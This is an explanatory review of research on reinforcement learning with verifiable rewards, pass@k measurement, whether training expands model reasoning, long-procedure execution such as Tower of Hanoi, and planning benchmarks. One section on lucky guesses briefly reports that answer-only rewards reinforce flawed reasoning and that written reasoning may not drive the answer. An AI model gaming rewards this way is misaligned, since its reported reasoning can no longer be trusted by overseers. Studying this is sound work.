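Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

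### Counting the problems a model can solve

Accuracy on a single try barely distinguishes a problem that a model solves occasionally from one that it never solves. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They usually sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

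The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain no correct answer. With eight answers, two of them correct, there are 56 ways to select three, and 20 of them contain only wrong answers. So pass@3 is 1 − 20/56, or about 0.64. The score for a whole test is the average pass@k over its problems.

A model can lead on pass@1 and still fall behind when k is large. Suppose a trained model can solve half the problems in a test, with a 0.8 chance per try on each, and never solves the rest. Its base model can solve 80% of the problems, but has only a 0.05 chance per try on each.

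| Tries (k) | Trained model: 0.5 × (1 − 0.2^k) | Base model: 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behave this way. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR, using six mathematics tests that ranged from school arithmetic to the 2024 AIME. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with images, but the starting models in those comparisons had already learned to follow instructions or to reason.

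In all three areas, the trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of technical problems with a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two trained models known for strong AIME results, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one try but fell behind with more. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

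Yue and colleagues then ran the training themselves. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, while pass@256 fell. The choice among six reinforcement learning algorithms made little difference. Trained models usually give less varied answers, but this seems to explain only part of the drop, because the trained model still trailed the base model at pass@256 after the researchers made its output equally varied.

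They also asked how likely the base model would have been to write the trained model's solutions. For this they used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the base model assigns to the token at position t, given the problem and the earlier tokens. A low perplexity means the base model gives the tokens a high probability. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the solutions the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding reasoning it already had but adds no new kind of reasoning. The perplexity test is weak evidence for this because it covered two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

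Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate long written solutions from a stronger teacher model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, and Yue and colleagues infer that it had acquired new ways of reasoning. Distillation can also be more effective than reinforcement learning for a smaller model. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, tried both on a model with 104 billion parameters. A first stage of reinforcement learning brought it to 71% on the 2024 AIME, while imitating solutions from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning brought it to 86%. But distillation needs a teacher, so it can't explain how the strongest models became strong. DeepSeek-R1 itself owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning.

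### Lucky guesses

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore count a solution only if its steps are also correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution's steps several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its results on the hardest problems by hand.

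They compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO, the version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but DAPO stayed well ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests, the base model already solved most problems correctly within a few tries, so there was little to gain. On Minerva, DAPO was no better than the base model, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

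Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some solutions themselves, focusing on problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. The model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems in school arithmetic and to 5 of 6 on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes are not all luck. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess.

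Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding answers alone tends to favour sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound solutions and 10% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. The mean reward is then 0.26, and the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones.

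That is only an average, and training still reinforces an unsound solution that happens to reach the correct answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those correct answers still relied on flawed steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that when training rewards only the answer, the written reasoning may have little influence on the answer or may not let a reader check whether the answer is right.

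### Too much practice on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but explain it differently. If a model gets one answer in eight right, its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it makes the model favour one way of solving it, which can make rare solutions to other problems even less likely.

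Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems 20 times, with eight answers per problem. The share of problems on which it got at least seven answers right rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, its success rate on two harder tests with a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had been wrong, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

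A model can learn from eight failures if the algorithm uses their scores directly. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1, so such an algorithm makes the eight wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which would give all eight an advantage of zero.

After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because the base model may have been able to solve the same problems, only rarely. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

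If the fall in pass@k comes from the training method, a different method should be able to avoid it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the quantity that training maximises, and in most of its experiments pass@k stayed above the base model's even at very large k. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained this way solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained version solved, and three more.

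Another proposal is to train for longer. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning produced new patterns of reasoning, but acknowledges some loss in pass@k. It attributes the earlier negative results to experiments that covered a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Chen and colleagues found that later training does harm, but they repeated one set of problems 20 times, and long training on many kinds of problem may well have a different effect.

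### Why training needs easy problems

Under GRPO, the model learns from a group of answers only if the group contains both right and wrong ones. If each of eight answers has probability p of being right, the group contains both kinds with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

| Chance of success per try | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

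*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR gives the model no training signal on the problems that most require new reasoning. Bachmann and Nagarajan raised the same difficulty for planning.

Easier problems can supply the signal if the method that solves them also works on harder ones. In January 2026, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues proved this for one task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of points, in any order, and gives a starting point on one chain. The model has to name the last point of that chain. It may write down other points on the way, but its reward depends only on its final answer. If the same conjecture holds as for the five-object puzzle, the model cannot solve long enough chains in a single pass, so it has to write out steps.

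Before training, the model moves partly at random. It follows links forwards more often than backwards, but sometimes jumps to the other chain. In a simplified version, it jumps to the matching point of the other chain with probability 0.1 at each step, and otherwise moves forwards. If it starts one link from the end, it finishes on the right chain 90% of the time, so avoiding a jump clearly raises the reward. If it starts 20 links away, it finishes on the right chain (1 + 0.8^20)/2 of the time, or 50.6%, so a better first step hardly changes the reward.

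The proof shows that if a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end, the model learns to follow the links forwards, and the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. It can then solve examples that start further away than any it trained on, because the same rule works at every point. If every example starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged even when the amount of training grows exponentially with the chain's length. When the model does learn, it takes the direct route, even though the reward does not penalise long answers and a model that wandered back and forth on the right chain would also score well.

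The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one layer and assumes that the model is already biased towards forward steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. The problems were systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. Apart from a format check, the reward again depended only on the final answer. The table shows accuracy on problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty measures how much reasoning a problem needs.

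| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems of difficulty 10 or below did far better at difficulty 15 than the model trained only at difficulty 15. This shows length generalisation, at least over a modest distance. The mixed problems were also more varied, but a separate experiment found that variety did not fully explain the result. Training only on very simple problems failed too, so the model also needs some that are challenging for it.

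Tang and colleagues found that their trained model could solve about two-thirds of the available mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens. They also found that using too many of these easy problems later in training wasted computing power and stalled the model's progress. They recommend raising the difficulty as the model improves.

### Familiar steps in unlikely sequences

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to see which choices training makes more likely. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written lines of possible play, and then with reinforcement learning on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right. Because chess has few legal moves in each position, they could calculate the probability of every move before and after reinforcement learning.

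If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's preferences in a uniform way, the new probability of a move a in a position s would be a power of the old one, rescaled so that all the moves add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha > 1$$

With α = 2, a move that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely, but the order of the moves never changes. This formula fitted the data only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which uniform sharpening cannot do. Training also strengthened wrong moves more often on the harder puzzles, which helps to explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 barely changed in the larger models.

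A move with a 4% chance will turn up at least once in 128 tries more than 99% of the time. But a puzzle may require several such moves in a row, and the chance of getting three is 0.04³, or about 1 in 16,000. Training that makes each move likely can therefore let a model find solutions it would almost never have completed before, even though none of the individual moves is new to it. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited by Shen and colleagues, similarly argue that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Shen and colleagues' own models still had trouble finding lines of more than five moves, because training widened their search more than it deepened it.

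The same effect appears in agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code, querying databases and crossing a frozen lake in a simple game. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of tries increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for single answers.

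The trained models' individual actions were no better on average. In the same situations, the trained version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chose a better action than the original in only 47% of the coding cases and 43% of the lake cases. But just after a mistake, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases. Starting from the same mistake, it finished the lake task 51% of the time, against 39% for the original model. When the agents had only a few turns, and so little chance to recover, most of the trained model's advantage disappeared.

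Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's behaviour was under the original model. The trained model's individual actions were only slightly less probable than the original model's own. These small differences added up over a whole successful attempt, including the written reasoning, and the full sequence was about e^228 times as probable under the trained model as under the original. Yue and colleagues' perplexity test could miss such a difference because it averages over tokens, and an answer can look ordinary at every token even if the base model would practically never write it in full.

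### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Tang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for any one token. After the first stage, it scored 84% on the 2026 AIME. It also learned faster than the 104-billion-parameter version. It reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller model reached 72% after 5,200.

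Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 during the first part of training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. They conclude that training has two phases: a first in which the model becomes able to solve new problems, and a longer second in which it solves them more reliably. The early rise is evidence against the view that RLVR never expands the set of problems a model can solve. The later plateau is harder to interpret, because a strong model with 1,024 tries may already solve all but a few of the contest problems.

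*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found losses instead. The study compared 14 open base models of up to 35 billion parameters with their released, finished versions. The tests required agents to use tools over several turns. The researchers gave the base models a simple harness, meaning software that passes on their actions and tolerates small formatting errors. With 128 tries, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B completed over 85% of the tasks on a simulated shopping site, while the finished version completed 56%.

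| Outcome over 128 tries on the shopping tasks | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0% | 26% |
| Succeeds sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44% |

In this case, larger models lost their lead over their base versions sooner. The smallest Gemma 4 model kept its lead for more than 128 tries, while the largest lost it after about three.

It is unclear how much of this loss comes from reinforcement learning. Developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, and finished versions usually learn from written examples and human preferences too. Oh and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking mode in their main tests, which removes the long chains of thought that RLVR trains. Zhu and colleagues changed only the reinforcement learning on the task, so their result is better evidence about what that training does.

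### When RLVR sharpens and when it extends

RLVR seems mainly to sharpen existing abilities when the model has met a subject often in pretraining and already solves most of the problems sometimes. School mathematics is the clearest case. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics, using probes to detect mistakes they had planted in the reasoning. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model's internal representation of mistakes hardly changed. The clear changes were at the token where the model gave its final answer. The study covers only one small model, and probes might miss other kinds of change.

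Reinforcement learning looks more like it extends a model's ability when the model starts out weak at a task but can still begin to learn it. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal conditions for checking whether a program's output is correct. Given 256 tries at each of 300 problems, the model solved 33 after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed only one that it had. Its lead over the earlier version narrowed from 13 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because it had solved almost all the problems, so more tries might shrink the lead further.

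Long tasks also leave more room for real gains, because a model may be capable of each step and still almost never complete the sequence. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better with two tries than its base model did with 16. The developers left out of the training any problem that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, yet the trained agent could solve 37% of these at least some of the time. Sixteen tries is a weak test, since the base models that Yue and colleagues studied often needed more than that to overtake the trained ones.

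Reinforcement learning still depends on what pretraining provides. In the chess experiments, a model's error in predicting human games before the puzzle training strongly predicted its score afterwards, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models trained on more games also improved faster. Tang and colleagues call pretraining a rigid upper bound, arguing that reinforcement learning cannot invent a proof technique that was missing from the data. Their experiments do not establish this, because they never removed a technique from the data to see whether the model could rediscover it.

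## Carrying out long procedures and plans

A model can fail at a long task because it never finds a working method, or because it makes a mistake while following one. Researchers call these planning failures and execution failures. Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions, usually in writing, rather than the latent planning studied in the rhyme experiments.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with a short method that can take many moves to carry out. It has three pegs, with a stack of discs on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves all but the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2^n − 1 moves. Ten discs need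 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The chance of a perfect run is p multiplied by itself once for every move. For ten discs:

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36 \qquad\qquad 0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s:

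$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing 69 steps without error if its accuracy per step is 99%, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks about ten times as long feasible.

Real models depart from these assumptions. A model that notices its mistakes can do better than the formula predicts. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player can always undo a legal but unhelpful move, so the mistake only adds extra moves. Errors can also make further errors more likely, in which case the model will do worse than the formula predicts.

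Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and scored only whether it added the right amount to the previous total. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. A likely reason is that models trained to predict the next word learn to continue a text in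 the same manner, including its mistakes.

Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. This may be due to reinforcement learning or to the removal of earlier reasoning from the model's input, and the experiment does not separate the two.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Addition is a relatively easy test because the numbers can be added in any order, whereas the moves in the Tower of Hanoi cannot be rearranged.

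### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and a program checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs | 2^n − 1 |
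| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. On small puzzles, versions of these models without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought until close to the point of collapse, then wrote shorter ones, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution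 algorithm in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Long answers also run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens cover only about 12 discs in Tower of Hanoi, and one model stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When asked for a program that solves 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

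Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs. They pointed out that output limits cannot explain the remaining failures, since the first wrong move with ten discs typically came at about move 100 of 1,023. Lawsen had also acknowledged that the collapse comes before the limit, and suggested that the models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can output. That would explain an incomplete list of moves but not an illegal move.

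Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had collapsed, so that early failure was a weakness of particular models.

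Apple's Tower of Hanoi result still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably execute a known procedure over a few hundred moves, even when they had the algorithm in front of them and more than enough room to write out the moves. It does not establish that such models cannot reason beyond a certain complexity. Lawsen's test indicates that they had the method, though programs for this puzzle are so common that the models may have recalled one.

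A fixed error rate doesn't fit the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With eight discs, it typically made its first error around move 50. If it made one error in 50 moves at every size, it would have solved only about 53% of the five-disc puzzles (0.98^31 ≈ 0.53). The model evidently made more errors per move on larger puzzles, possibly because models usually went straight to listing the moves on these puzzles, without writing down where the discs were after each one. They then had to track the discs in their activations, which the experiments with rearranged objects showed is difficult over a long sequence.

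### Splitting the work and checking it

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each call receives a general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. These inputs are enough to follow a well-known method that alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc.

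MAKER asks for several answers to each step and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance of accepting the right one is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run with 20 discs:

| Lead required (k) | Single answers 99% accurate | Single answers 99.9% accurate |
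|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The researchers used a lead of three votes. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation rises only slightly faster than the length of the task. Voting on long stretches of moves would take far more computation, because separate attempts would rarely agree on the whole stretch.

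The calculation assumes that errors in separate answers to the same step are independent. Some steps were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers.

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of discs increased. This supports the idea that a single move is no harder in a large tower than in a small one, and that the difficulty comes from producing many moves in one text. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the task, but they asked for several moves at once and did not take votes.

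MAKER shows that a harness can help a model execute a plan, but very little about whether the model can find one. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and each step had one right answer, so votes could converge on it. They report promising early results with a version that divides up large multiplications by itself. *LEAD* (2026) also treats splitting as necessary for long execution, but found that fully isolating the steps makes a local error irreversible. Its method has the model look a few steps ahead and combines the overlapping predictions, which keeps enough context for the model to correct a mistake.

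A model can also have a program carry out the steps. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model received the terms found so far and a fresh set of examples. It had to work out what the known terms contributed to each example, cancel that out, and identify the next term from what remained. As the number of known terms grew, the models' accuracy on the next term collapsed, sooner for small models than for frontier ones. Neither small nor frontier models collapsed this way when they could write and run code.

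Koplow and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure to reason beyond the training distribution. But more known terms only add bookkeeping, since each one requires another calculation for every example. The models' success with code suggests that they understood what to do but could not carry it out at that scale. So even frontier models can fail at a long calculation when they have to do it in text.

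### Judging whether a string fits a grammar

Some tasks require search as well as careful execution. In *RELIC*, a study published in July 2026, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models an invented grammar and asked whether the grammar could generate a particular string. Suppose S can become A B, A can become C D, and C, D and B stand for the words "p", "q" and "r". Starting from S, these rules generate "p q r" but not "q p r". With hundreds of rules, a string can be divided in many ways, and the model may have to try many of them before it can answer.

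The researchers generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules that split one symbol into two, and strings of up to 50 words. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70%, GPT-4.1 mini 63%, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all the models scored close to 50% on the largest grammars.

Standard methods for this problem take time proportional to the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times the work. The models' chains of thought grew more slowly than that, peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length, and then got shorter as the strings got longer. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. These models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but as the strings got longer, they increasingly guessed from superficial features such as length.

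Petty and colleagues infer that o3 and o4-mini also switched to guessing, because their token use followed the same pattern. OpenAI does not reveal those models' full reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check this. The pattern resembles the shrinking effort in Apple's puzzles, but output limits are an unlikely cause here because the final answer is a single word. The researchers tested these models in April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

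### Blocksworld and classical planners

Researchers in AI planning have long tested systems on Blocksworld, a version of Apple's block puzzle. The task is to turn one arrangement of stacks into another by moving one block at a time, picking up only blocks with nothing on top of them. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), ordinary language models consistently failed with more than a few blocks, even when they wrote out their steps.

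The "Mystery" version keeps the rules but replaces the meaningful names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7". The change doesn't affect a program that uses only the formal rules, so a drop in a model's score indicates that the model was relying on the meanings of the words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on both versions, but the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to reach a correct Mystery solution.

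These tests used small problems. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) used 600 Blocksworld problems with only three to five blocks each. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, they gave three classical planners, programs that search for a valid sequence of actions, 30 minutes per task.

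| Solver | Tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the competition's winners. When the tasks lacked meaningful names, it still nearly matched the best of them. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can do now.

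Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain despite the random names, for example by noticing that the rules described Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight domains, where knowledge from training may have helped. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven both in these domains and in the four it never recognised, so recognition cannot account for most of its success.

The models did best where they could repeat one pattern of actions. In Spanner, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 38. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from there, a method that always works and needs hardly any search. The planners solved more tasks than Gemini in Sokoban (22 to 15) and Rovers (34 to 16). They also solved all 45 tasks in Miconic, where lifts carry passengers, while Gemini solved 36. Taking passengers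 one at a time always works in Miconic, so Gemini's failures were probably mistakes in carrying out long plans. However, GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

As with River Crossing, the length of a plan is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes this point about its own tasks, in which long plans for moving balls repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans involve goals that interfere with each other. Its benchmark also includes tasks with no solution, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck is missing. Corrêa and colleagues counted valid plans, which does not test whether a model can recognise that none exists.

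The comparison also accepted any valid plan, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. They typically solve tasks within seconds on a single processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Every task stated its rules in full, so the models did not have to discover how an unfamiliar game works.

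## Generalisation in small models whose training data are fully known

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved planning tasks with random names, but nobody outside Google knows how many similar tasks were in its training data. To avoid this uncertainty, researchers train a small transformer from scratch on examples they generated themselves. They can leave out one combination of operations or one length of problem and be sure that the model was never trained on it. But because the model is trained on nothing else, its failures may come from its narrow training data rather than a limit of transformers in general.

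### Letter strings in DataAlchemy

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* introduces DataAlchemy, an environment of this kind. Its standard items are the 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings of four letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other rotates the string by one place. Each problem involves two operations, and the model writes the string after the first, then the final answer. The default model is a tiny version of GPT-2 with four layers, four attention heads and vectors of 32 numbers. It has about 50,000 parameters, not counting those that represent tokens and positions.

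The researchers trained the model on some pairs of operations and tested it on replacing the letters twice.

| Pairs of operations in training | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|
| Replace, replace | 100% |
| The other three pairs | 0.01% |
| One pair that combines replacing and rotating | 0% |
| Rotate, rotate | 0% |

Other changes reduced accuracy just as much. After training on four-letter strings, the model got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right, because it added or dropped letters to produce a chain of the usual length. After training on two operations, it failed on one and on three. Inserting random tokens into the question also reduced accuracy, though changing words other than the letters and operations had little effect.

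The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "largely a brittle mirage", a form of pattern matching that works only close to the training data. They say these principles also apply to large pretrained models.

### How far the "mirage" result carries

The errors in the second row of the table suggest a narrower explanation. The model always got the first step right and almost always got the second wrong. In its training data, whenever the first step was a replacement, the second was a rotation, so the model rotated here too. Both "follow the second instruction" and "after a replacement, rotate" fitted this data, and the model learned the wrong rule. It was right only when both rules gave the same result, as with ANAN, which becomes NANA either way. This happens with 26 strings, about 0.006% of the total, which rounds to the score in the table.

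The last row is even weaker evidence about reasoning. The symbol for replacing letters was absent from that model's training data, so the model had no way to learn what it meant. Adding about 0.015% of the unseen data was generally enough for the model to learn a new case quickly. The researchers call this a patch, but for the held-out pair, the model may equally have learned both operations already and lacked only evidence about how to combine them. They found similar results with models of other sizes, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a larger model trained on the same few pairs faces the same ambiguity.

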